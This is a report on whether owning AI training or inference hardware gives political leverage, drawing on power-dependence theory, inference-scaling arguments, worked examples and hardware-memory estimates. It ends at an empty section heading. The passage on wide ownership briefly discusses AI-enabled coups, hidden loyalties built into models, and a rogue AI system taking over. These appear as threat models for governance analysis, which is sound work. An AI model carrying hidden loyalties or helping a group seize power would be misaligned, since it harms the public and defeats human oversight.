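# Training Hardware and Running Hardware as Sources of Political Leverage in AI

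## What it means to train a model, to run one, and to have leverage

Modern AI models are computer programs whose behaviour comes from very large sets of numbers rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Making such a model (training) and using it (running) both take compute, or computing capacity, measured in specialised chips or arithmetic operations. Training a leading model takes an enormous concentration of chips, which few organisations have. Running a finished model can take anything from a phone to a hall full of servers, so the hardware for training and the hardware for running can have different owners. Governments have come to treat compute as strategic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how states were already subsidising chip factories, building public machines for researchers and restricting exports.

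The political value of owning either training hardware or running hardware is less obvious. A hospital, a ministry or a private person may own machines that can run a capable model made by someone else, and may hope that this gives them some protection against the few organisations that make the best models. Whether it does depends a good deal on what they are afraid of.

### Training and inference

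A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Numbers called weights record the strengths of the connections between these units. During training, a computer feeds examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first stage, pre-training on a broad mass of text, images or audio, that lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

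Inference is the use of a finished model. When somebody types a question, the computer splits it into tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It then uses the model's weights to calculate the next token, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Inference does not change the weights. The finished model is a file, and running it requires neither the training data nor the training machines. Anyone with the file, suitable software and enough memory can run the model, and can copy it as often as storage allows. Sastry and colleagues point out that trained models are easy to share and that one person's use does not reduce another's, whereas chips are physical objects that an owner can withhold.

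A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the file of weights for anyone to download, and closed if the developer keeps the file and lets others use the model only through a service. People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Anyone who downloads the weights has enough to run and modify the model, but not enough to make the next one.

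Training also requires closer connections between chips than running a model does. Each chip does its share of a calculation, and the chips must combine their results before the next adjustment to the model, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the cluster on which a project called Solar Open trained a model. It had 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 machines, including three spare machines. Each chip's link to the others in its machine carried 1.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions, and the network linked each machine to the rest at 3.2 terabits a second. This cluster is small compared with those used for frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

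A training run can use chips in more than one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs that one organisation coordinates across distant data centres, such as GPT-4.5, from runs to which a community contributes machines without a central coordinator, such as INTELLECT-1. Spreading a run across sites makes it harder to detect and forbid, but someone still has to obtain the chips.

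One machine is often enough for inference. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) puts the limit for a single device at about 70 billion parameters (in practice, weights) if each is stored at reduced precision. *Who Else Is In?* (2026), a study of collusion among AI agents, ran open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia A100 chip with 40 gigabytes of memory, and models of 12 to 20 billion on two. These runs took about 120 chip-hours in total. For closed models, the study sent requests to the vendors and used no chips of its own. Nvidia, which sells the hardware, lists a 2-billion-parameter model running on a small board with 8 gigabytes of memory.

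Qwen 3.8 is one of the largest downloadable models. Its weights fill 4,892 gigabytes, according to the *AWS Deployment Reference*, a guide to running open-weight models on Amazon's cloud. No single ordinary server for rent there can hold them, so the user has to link several servers or rent a rack-sized system. Anyone is allowed to run such a model, but only people with access to that much hardware can do so.

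One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but a popular service gives so many answers that the total is large. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went on inference, based partly on an older Amazon estimate of 90 per cent for its own workload. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) repeats a reported ratio of about one part training to four parts inference. These figures are rough and dated, but they make it clear that "inference hardware" includes some of the largest data centres in the world as well as personal laptops.

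The line between training a model and running one has also become less clear. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when the operator lets them take more steps. Omaar's *US AI Policy Is Stuck in Training Mode* treats OpenAI's o1 as the turning point and criticizes American policy for still treating compute as if only training mattered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes more cautiously that observers can currently tell training from inference workloads by their computational signatures, but that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. The change matters for power because hardware for running models now improves the quality of answers to some degree, as well as increasing their number.

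### Three ways to use a model, and who can stop each

In this report, a trainer is an organisation that trains frontier models. A holder is a person, firm or state that owns hardware able to run models but does not train frontier models. Holders and people without suitable hardware can access a model in three main ways.

| Way of using a model | Who has the weights | Whose hardware | Who can stop the use |
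|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's service | The developer | The developer's or its cloud supplier's | The developer, its cloud supplier, or a government with authority over either |
| An open-weight model on rented servers | The user | A cloud company's | The cloud company, or a government with authority over it |
| An open-weight model on one's own hardware | The user | The user's | A government that can reach the premises; otherwise only a failure of power or parts |

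When a developer offers a model as a service, it sees the requests, sets the price, chooses which version runs and can close accounts. It can also fix a fault for every customer at once. A government can act through the developer. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the withdrawal of two models from all customers, and *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) later reported access returning from 1 July.

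A customer who rents servers to run an open-weight model depends on a cloud company instead of the model's developer. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute in foreign or foreign-owned data centres may be open to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference, and they describe a market outside China dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American companies. There are smaller obstacles too. According to the *AWS Deployment Reference*, Amazon's managed service for importing a customer's own model could take none of five leading open-weight models, because it did not support their designs. A customer would have to rent more basic servers and do more of the work. But a customer who falls out with one cloud company can take the same weights to another, which is not possible with a closed model whose developer has cut off access.

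On the user's own hardware, neither developer nor landlord has a switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional: a developer can open a closed model later, but cannot close an open one. The developer also loses the ability to monitor use or roll the model back. Their framework treats this chiefly as a safety problem, since the same facts protect a criminal and a clinic, though they list privacy and offline use among the benefits. (One of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.)

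Even so, there are limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can take a model down. Anyone who hasn't already downloaded it may then struggle to find a copy. Chips wear out, and the replacements come from a highly concentrated industry. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a possible policy of remote enforcement through the hardware itself, which would add remote controls to machines that now lack them. Having the weights of a current model also doesn't entitle anyone to the weights of later ones.

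### Leverage as dependence

Leverage is the ability to get concessions from others because they depend on something one controls. The classic statement of the idea comes from sociology. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) objected to the habit of ranking people or groups by how powerful they are. He argued that power is a property of a relation, so calling someone powerful is meaningless without specifying over whom.

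Emerson then tied power to need. The dependence of B on A rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and falls with how easily B can reach those goals elsewhere. The power of each side equals the dependence of the other:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

P stands for the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in the other, whether or not it ever tries. A provider that has never threatened a customer may still have a good deal of power over that customer. Emerson specified only the direction in which each of the two ingredients of dependence affects it, and left how they combine numerically to observation. He insisted, however, that the cost of an alternative belongs in the assessment.

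Suppose an accountancy firm drafts its reports with a closed model. The firm depends heavily on the provider if the reports matter and no other tool can draft them adequately. If an open-weight model on the firm's own server would work nearly as well, the provider can extract only about as much as switching would cost the firm. If the open-weight model works badly or needs machines the firm can't afford, it hardly reduces the dependence. Better and cheaper alternatives give more protection, even if no one ever uses them.

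Emerson listed four ways in which the weaker party B can balance such a relation. B can come to want the thing less. B can find other sources, as a holder does by downloading weights and buying a server. B can give A more reason to value the relation, as a state might by offering a trainer electricity or data-centre sites. Or B can combine with others on whom A relies, so that A cannot turn from one to the next, as several governments would by buying AI services jointly. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which B merely gets used to the demand. A firm that rewrites its privacy policy so that a provider may keep its data has made that demand less painful but is just as exposed to the next one.

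The two equations also separate two meanings of "power", which Cohen (2005), in *The Macrofoundation of Monetary Power*, calls autonomy and influence. Autonomy is the freedom to act without yielding to outside pressure, and influence is the capacity to make others yield. Cohen argues that a state can have autonomy without influence, but cannot have influence in a given matter without a fair degree of autonomy.

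In Emerson's terms, a holder gains independence by depending less on the trainer, and gains influence only if the trainer or somebody else comes to depend on the holder. Buying a server and downloading a model increases the holder's independence but not its influence. For example, a town council that runs its own model can refuse a provider's new conditions, but it cannot impose conditions of its own unless it has spare capacity that others need.

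Cohen was writing about currencies and trade deficits, so applying the argument to AI is an analogy, though it holds up reasonably well. It also suggests that a trainer may have influence over its customers while being subject to pressure from its cloud provider or its government. According to Sastry and colleagues, most major developers of large models in 2024 either belonged to one of the big cloud companies or relied on a partnership with one.

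### Five dangers

Dependence on a supplier is only part of the worry about a few organisations training the best models. A holder may fear being cut off, having terms dictated to it, being outmatched, being outnumbered, or being steered by the model's maker, and these problems have different remedies.

The most obvious form of leverage is the power to cut off access. For example, a translator with a deadline might open the AI service she uses and find that the provider no longer accepts customers from her country. She needs a model that will still run tomorrow, even if it is not the best one.

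More often, the provider continues the service but changes the conditions. A small law firm, for example, may be able to use the model it wants only if the provider keeps a copy of whatever the firm sends. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with its Fable 5 model, to study and block attempts to get around the safeguards, and conceded that the change had real downsides with customers. Price is also a condition. Fortune (2026) reported in July that runaway AI bills were making companies reconsider where they used the most powerful models, and that open-weight models often cost less even after paying for servers. A firm that can switch to one of these has an alternative, which reduces its dependence in Emerson's scheme.

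A shopkeeper renewing her lease checks the draft with a model on her laptop. The landlord's agent has used a stronger model, and the draft contains a rent-review formula whose effect her model misses. She is at a disadvantage, although nobody has cut her off from anything or changed her terms. Emerson's theory can stretch to cover this case, since she depends on the landlord for her shop, but a second supplier of equally weak models wouldn't help her. Her disadvantage depends on how much weaker her model is and how much that difference matters for the task.

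An opponent can also win by running the same model on more machines. Residents might use an open-weight model to write forty letters against a building scheme. The building company could then run thousands of copies of that model and send the planning office a detailed, individually worded reply to every point, along with several hundred new submissions. Each copy is no more capable than the residents' own, so the company's advantage comes from having more inference hardware. With a reasoning model, the company could instead use its extra hardware to reason for longer about each reply, and so gain an advantage in quality too.

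The remaining danger is in the downloaded model itself. A school might run an open-weight model on its own server to help with history homework, with no provider monitoring its use or charging for it, and pupils could still get a slanted account of a border dispute because the maker trained the model to give one. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open-weight models, biases and other flaws in those models spread to all the applications, and that a corrected version helps only those who install it. Disconnecting the server from the internet would not remove the slant, because it is in the weights. Open weights would allow the school to retrain the model on further examples, but someone would first have to notice the slant.

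## Theoretical arguments about which kind of ownership gives power

Writers on AI governance disagree about whether power comes mainly from training models or from running them, and about whether people are safer when many of them own the hardware that runs models. Several of the arguments rest on forecasts, but much of the disagreement arises because some tasks reward doing the work well, while others reward only doing it better than somebody else.

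### Training as the source of power

The argument that power comes from training begins with the fact that a frontier training run is hard to hide and easy to stop. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that let a government control compute. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable, since whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also highly concentrated. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre chips.

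Sastry and colleagues add that more training compute has reliably produced more capable models. The compute used to train notable models grew about 350-million-fold in thirteen years. If both premises hold, whoever controls the large concentrations of chips controls who can make a frontier model.

A finished model is much harder to control. Sastry and colleagues rate it low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. People can copy the weights, compress the model to fit smaller machines, and change its behaviour with a little further training. They conclude that rules about use will miss many copies, so regulators must cover training as well. The same facts can reassure someone who holds a copy, because a copy that a regulator can't find is also hard to take away.

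The argument shows that a state with authority over chips has leverage over trainers, but not that trainers have leverage over anyone else. That would require other people to keep needing the newest model. The argument also distinguishes training only from small-scale running, because serving thousands of users takes thousands of chips in a data centre too. A ministry that runs a model for a whole population is about as easy to find, and to cut off from chips, as a company that trains one.

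Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply a reason why other people might go on needing the newest model. In their formal model, an investor spends a sum i on training and gets a model with performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives the number of arithmetic operations that a sum of money buys, which rises as chips get cheaper. The function f_a gives the performance those operations achieve, which rises as algorithms improve. Together, these improvements have made it very cheap to match old results. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

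Pilz and his co-authors argue that improving efficiency has two effects. Through the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Through the performance effect, a given sum of money buys more performance over time, which benefits the richest investors along with everyone else. They imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with a certain useful ability. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets the ability first, then the company, then the individual. By then, the large investor has abilities that the other two lack.

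How much the lead is worth depends on how performance grows with effective compute, which Pilz and his co-authors leave open. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount to performance, a leader who spends 100 times as much as a follower stays two of these steps ahead however efficient training becomes, because efficiency gains multiply both sides' effective compute equally. If the cost of a given performance falls fourfold a year, the rate that the philosopher Toby Ord used in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the follower reaches the leader's present level in about 3.3 years, but by then the leader has moved up another two steps.

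When performance is measured by error rate, however, the leader's advantage can shrink in absolute terms while staying the same in relative terms. Suppose that each hundredfold increase in effective compute halves the error rate, and that the follower's model now fails in 20 per cent of cases and the leader's in 10. If both become a hundred times more efficient, their error rates fall to 10 and 5 per cent, and a second such gain reduces them to 5 and 2.5. The leader's model still makes half as many mistakes, but the difference has shrunk from ten percentage points to two and a half. An office that pays somebody to correct each mistake therefore has less reason to buy the better model, while a chess player, who only has to blunder less often than the opponent, has about as much reason as before.

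MIT IDE (2026), a brief from the Initiative on the Digital Economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defends the more hopeful reading. It argues that each additional dollar of training compute brings a smaller improvement, so "meek" models, which developers train with modest resources, will approach the best ones. Pilz and his co-authors partly agree, because some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs were reading handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and a voice control that needs to recognise only a few commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary. Once leaders reach a ceiling, they cannot improve further and others can catch up.

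But they also point out that leaders don't hold their spending constant. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leading developers have also become more secretive about their algorithms, so followers may not get the full gain in efficiency. *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s and finds the trend discouraging, because computers became smaller and more widely distributed in the 1970s, whereas AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres. Diminishing returns help followers only if they outweigh the growth in leaders' spending.

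Holders' position changes when a trainer publishes weights. The basic model assumes that people can use only what they train themselves, but Pilz and his co-authors later drop that assumption and note that a release lets others avoid the cost of training altogether. For a holder, the access effect therefore depends on a trainer's decision to publish and on the cost of running the model. The running cost is falling. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes commercial pressure towards lighter and more capable models, while better hardware makes them easier to run. The paper is concerned with misuse, but a village surgery benefits from the same trend. The trainer still decides what to publish, and can release an older model while keeping the newest one private.

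### Running as the source of power

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) starts from reports that training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because developers were running short of high-quality text. Reasoning models offered another way to improve results, by running for longer. If progress comes increasingly from this, having the weights matters less and having hardware to run them on matters more.

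The strength of this argument depends on how well inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ord draws on earlier research suggesting that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can help as much as using three to ten times as much pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. The February 2025 version of the paper turned this into a rule of thumb, in which a tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times as much inference compute as usual should perform about as well as a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ operations, because four tenfold increases in inference count as 2.8 tenfold increases in pre-training.

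Such a multiplier is affordable for one question and ruinous for all of them. Ord's accounting shows why. The compute that a model uses over its lifetime is roughly:

C ≈ ND + C_post + dNI

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of answers the model gives, and I the number of tokens it produces for each answer. The terms stand for pre-training, post-training and running the model. With rough figures for a GPT-4-class model (N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 1,000), running overtakes pre-training after ten billion answers.

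The formula also shows how much compute a user saves by downloading a model's weights for free. Ignoring post-training, if the model gives exactly ten billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, pre-training accounts for half the compute behind each answer, and the user is spared that half. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens instead, pre-training accounts for only about 1 per cent, and the user still has to supply the other 99 per cent or so.

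This applies when the extra inference goes into answering users' questions, which Ord calls inference at deployment. In the February version, he thought the weights might be "much less valuable" to people who download them, and might also be less dangerous. In the milder October version, he wrote that scaling at deployment would "somewhat lower" the importance of open-weight models. He also added an exception for people who want excellent results on just a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. They could get those results from more models by letting the models think for longer.

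Ord raises the exception as a danger, but it applies equally to legitimate holders. A hospital can run its own server overnight on one baffling case, but not on every letter it sends out. Owning a modest machine therefore protects someone with a few important questions better than someone with many ordinary ones. It also protects less well against a rich opponent, who can pay for longer thinking on every question. Ord notes that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference compute.

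Developers can instead use the extra inference to make the next model, which has quite different consequences for open weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. A neural network picked out promising moves, and a search procedure ran it thousands of times to look further ahead, which produced better play than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with search, which improved its play without search, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days and 29 million games, the final network had an estimated rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it.

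Applied to language models, this procedure would train the benefit of long reasoning into the weights, so the model could answer well without reasoning for long. A holder who could download those weights would benefit greatly, because the trainer would already have paid for the expensive computation. If the trainer kept the weights private, the holder would have no good substitute and might not even know what was missing. Ord warns that companies could substantially improve their best models internally without anyone outside finding out. Using inference during training therefore makes open weights more valuable, but it also gives a trainer more reason to stop publishing them.

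AlphaGo Zero's two ratings also show how much running hardware can matter when both sides have the same weights. Taken literally, a difference of 2,130 rating points means the network without search has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of beating the same network with search. Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine the winner and the program can practise against itself indefinitely. Ord expects extra inference to help most where a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming, or where the work would take a person a long time.

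In October 2025 there was little evidence about which use of inference would dominate. Ord found "inconclusive support" for the view that deployment would dominate in xAI's Grok 4, which had used about 10²⁶ operations in post-training without improving greatly. He also thought it was a reason for caution that no laboratory was known to have repeated AlphaGo Zero's success with a language model. He expected developers to use inference in both ways.

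There is still a good case that training is the source of power, because the organisations that train the best models also own or rent enormous numbers of chips and can switch them to running the model as soon as training ends. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips behind a frontier training run could serve "millions" of copies. Even if each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips could run tens of thousands of copies. Training also matters because a model can use a vast amount of thinking time only if its developer has trained it to do so. When hardware for running models becomes more important, large cloud companies and states with their own data centres gain a good deal, while the owner of a single server gains very little relative to them.

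### Whether wide ownership protects people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues for spreading capable AI as widely as possible. Its central comparison is with resource-rich states, which can neglect their citizens because their wealth comes from natural resources rather than from taxing people's work. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies everywhere would similarly lose a reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine propose keeping people useful by giving them AI that makes their own skill and local knowledge more productive, so that powerful institutions still need them.

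Drago and Laine's plan includes hardware for running models. They want small businesses to adapt models to their own knowledge, keep control of their data and run models on their own machines, and they hope that every home may eventually have a suitable chip. They also want open-weight models to hold prices down. Their worst case is an AI worker that costs about $20,000 a year, which is cheap enough for a company to replace an employee but too expensive for the employee to hire. Competition from open-weight models should shorten the time that AI workers stay at that price.

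One objection is that dangerous people would get the same tools. Drago and Laine respond with d/acc, an idea from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. It means developing technologies that favour defence, so that society can tolerate widespread capability without a central authority restricting it. They suggest using AI to rewrite insecure software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing wastewater for new diseases. Without these defences, governments frightened by a catastrophe would probably centralise control, which they regard as the surest way to bring on the curse.

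This answer works better in some fields than in others. An owner can fix a software flaw before an attacker finds it, but Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. They cite a review of military technologies in which the balance between attack and defence varied widely. Where attack has the advantage, wide distribution needs a justification other than defence.

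Drago and Laine acknowledge other difficulties. Services can run models cheaply because they pool the requests of many users, and a household with its own chip loses that saving. They expect people to add value to AI's work for at least a few years, but do not claim that this will be permanent. They also consider the possibility that when powerful AI becomes cheap, richer organisations will buy something more powerful and overpower everyone else. They say this depends on whether additional intelligence brings increasing or decreasing returns, and they know of no general argument for either.

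Their opponents think that wide ownership of ordinary models does little to restrain the people at the top. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that can do the work of these people would remove that check. A small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems might then plan, persuade and break into computer networks in ways that nobody else could match. Wide ownership of older models would not make this access any less exclusive. The three also worry that a trainer might build hidden loyalties into a model that other people use.

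The best reply is that exclusive access is worth only as much as the lead it provides. If downloadable models follow a few months behind, a group has less time to exploit its advantage, and the institutions it attacks have better tools to notice and resist. Drago and Laine argue similarly that a rogue AI system would have a harder time taking over a world full of capable AI, unless it could improve itself extremely fast. The reply is weaker if nobody outside can see the lead, and Ord's account of inference inside training suggests how such a lead could arise. It is also weaker if a few months is enough for the group to succeed.

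*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a problem that requires neither a coup nor a dominant trainer. People influence governments and economies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because their work and spending are needed. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A company that wants workers and customers has to offer people something they want. If machines do the work more cheaply, this pressure weakens. Deliberate influence weakens too, because a strike does not hurt an employer that does not need the strikers.

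Competition would make the change hard to refuse, because a firm that insists on human supervision of every decision may lose business to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues expect the more cautious firms to disappear. They describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable wealth through shares or public payments but gradually lose their say over the economy. In the extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land and energy because AI systems can use those resources more profitably.

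They write about capital in general, but the argument also applies to chips. For example, a translator might own a server and run an excellent open-weight model on it. No provider could cut her off, but her clients could run the same model and stop sending her work. In Emerson's terms, this setup would end her dependence on a trainer without making anyone depend on her.

Drago and Laine could reply that the translator needs the kind of advantage they propose, in addition to a general model. If she has adapted her model to the habits of one industry and kept the data to herself, clients may still come to her. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competitors will have every reason to collect the same knowledge, and that the pressure to remove people from the process will continue. Her specialised model protects her only for a time, and how long depends on how quickly AI takes over the rest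 of the job.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination needs a defence, because if millions of people lose their incomes, it is not obvious who will keep buying what the data centres produce, or why voters would accept this while they still have votes. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that AI systems and the firms that use them may increasingly buy from one another, which is possible, though no such economy has been observed.

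### Leverage as a difference in value

A simple model makes it easier to see where these arguments really conflict. Let V_new be what the newest model is worth to a holder each year, before any payment to the trainer. Let V_own be what the holder gets from the best model it can run unaided, after paying for hardware, power and staff. The trainer's leverage L then has an upper limit:

L ≤ V_new − V_own

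This quantifies Emerson's point about alternatives. If a trainer demands more than the difference, in money or in unwelcome conditions, the holder is better off with its own machine. The trainer's actual leverage will often be lower than this limit, because another trainer may offer something comparable and because a trainer that carries out its threat loses a customer.

Two hypothetical cases give very different results. A clinic uses AI to turn dictated notes into letters, which have to be accurate and clear but don't have to be better than anyone else's. A building firm uses AI to prepare a bid for a contract that would bring it a profit of £1 million. Its only competitor uses the newest model. The firm has a 50 per cent chance of winning with the newest model, 10 per cent with its own older model, and 2 per cent with no AI. Its expected profit is therefore £500,000, £100,000 or £20,000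 respectively.

| | Clinic's letters | Builder's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Value with the newest model | £100,000 | £500,000 |
| Value with the holder's own model | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| Value with no AI | £30,000 | £20,000 |
| Most a trainer can extract if the holder has no model of its own | £70,000 | £480,000 |
| Most a trainer can extract if the holder has one | £10,000 | £400,000 |

Owning a server removes six-sevenths of the trainer's possible leverage over the clinic, but only a sixth of its possible leverage over the builder. The two older models might be identical and make equally few mistakes. They differ in value because the clinic's model only has to be good enough, while the builder's has to be at least as good as somebody else's.

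When customers compete with each other, a trainer can also exploit their rivalry. Suppose it offers its newest model to only one of the two builders. That builder then has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the other, with an older model, has a 10 per cent chance. Being the favoured customer is worth up to £800,000, twice as much as before. The clinic doesn't face this pressure, because its letters get no worse when another clinic's improve.

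The two cases diverge further over time. A year later, a newer model would write letters that need slightly less correcting, so the clinic's V_new rises to £101,000. Its own model still produces letters worth £90,000, so the limit on leverage rises by only £1,000. The competing builder buys the newer model, and the firm's chance of winning with its old one drops from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. V_own falls to £40,000, although nothing on the firm's server has changed. If the newest model still gives the firm an even chance, the limit rises to £460,000. A holder in a contest has to replace its model about as often as its opponents do, so the lag between closed and downloadable models matters much more to the builder than to the clinic.

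Many occupations include both kinds of task. Pilz and his colleagues list law, financial trading and entertainment as fields where a small advantage can bring a large reward, but a solicitor who argues cases in court also drafts routine wills. Real contests may also be less lopsided than the invented one if the weaker side can win by knowing the site or the client better. Only experiments can show how much difference a stronger model makes. As a first approximation, the access effect describes the clinic's position and the performance effect describes the builder's.

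Running hardware affects the trainer's leverage through V_own. A holder with more chips can let its AI model think longer or handle more work, which raises V_own and reduces that leverage. But in a contest, a competitor with the same weights and 100 times the hardware can lower the holder's V_own without any trainer being involved. Publishing better weights would not restore the balance, because the competitor could download them too.

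The formula also leaves out some losses of power. It assumes that a holder knows what its own model is worth, but the holder may be wrong if the maker has given the model a slant that nobody has noticed. The formula also measures leverage only over people who can still gain from using AI. For the translator whose clients have left, the newest model and her own are both worth nothing, so the difference between them is zero and no trainer has leverage over her, even though she has lost her work.

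## Calculations of what a given stock of hardware can do

What a holder can do without a trainer depends partly on physical quantities, such as the size of the model its machines can store and the number of requests they can handle at once. Anyone can roughly estimate these quantities from published specifications. Most of the estimates are upper limits, because real systems don't use all of their capacity.

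### Which models fit on which machines

A machine can run a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in its memory. Their size is the number of parameters multiplied by the storage each one takes. Developers often train with two bytes per parameter, and users can compress the finished model to about half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, is a good test case because it is large and anyone can download it. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*). Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, so its weights are divided into groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The machine still has to store all the experts, because the next token may need different ones.

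At half a byte per parameter, Ergo's weights take 550 gigabytes. Real files are larger, partly because developers leave some weights at higher precision. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, and Raschka's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Latent MoE* puts its 4-bit version at about 330 gibibytes, or 354 gigabytes. That is 0.64 bytes per parameter. At the same ratio, Ergo's weights would take about 709 gigabytes.

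The extra 159 gigabytes matter because a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the simple estimate but not for the realistic one. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives up to 1.4 terabytes for servers with eight newer chips, and 14 or 20 terabytes for Nvidia's racks of 72 chips. Ergo therefore fits on one of the newer servers with memory left over.

Most language models keep some intermediate results in memory for every token they have read or written, so that they don't have to calculate them again. For Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model, these results take about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 33 gigabytes, more than the memory of a good gaming card. Newer designs need less. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, for instance, 48 of the 108 layers are of a type called Mamba-2, which stores the same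 amount of data however long the text gets.

The table applies the ratio of 0.64 bytes to models of very different sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Approximate size of weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 4B | 4.2 billion | 2.7 GB | A recent phone |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 27 billion | 17 GB | One gaming card with 24 or 32 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 354 GB | A server with eight H100 chips |
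| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 479 GB | A large desk-side workstation, or a server with eight 96 GB workstation cards |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 709 GB | A server with eight newer data-centre chips |

The two machines listed for GLM 5.2 come from *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk by the founder of a company that helps customers run their own models. Osman also describes GPT-4o-level quality on an iPhone but names no model or test to support this.

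Prices rise steeply between the second row and the last. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a 32-gigabyte gaming card, cost under $2,500 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which estimated that models running on such a card trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes that an H100, a data-centre chip, rents for $2 an hour. Eight chips at that rate cost $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year, and the newer chips that Ergo needs usually cost more. A hospital or a mid-sized firm can afford this, but a household can't.

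A model may still be hard to install on hardware with enough memory. Ergo works with the two most popular programs for running open-weight models, but Amazon tuned it for its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easy it would initially be to run Ergo on other hardware.

Some closed models would be too large for most hardware owners to run even if the developers published the weights. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that Anthropic's Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters. At 0.64 bytes each, the parameters would fill 6.4 terabytes and so require a rack. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, but frontier developers can design models for racks that few others have.

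A given card can run increasingly capable models. Osman cites a study of 51 open base models, which found that the number of parameters needed for a given score on five tests halved about every three and a half months. He predicts that a 32-gigabyte card will run a model as good as GLM 5.2 in about 18 months. Going from GLM 5.2's 744 billion parameters to 40 billion, which would fit on the card, takes a little over four halvings, or about 15 months, so his prediction is roughly consistent with the study. The five tests may not represent the work people want done, and the trend may slow. Trainers can also use these improvements to make their largest models better, as Pilz and his colleagues would expect from the performance effect.

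### Speed and cost

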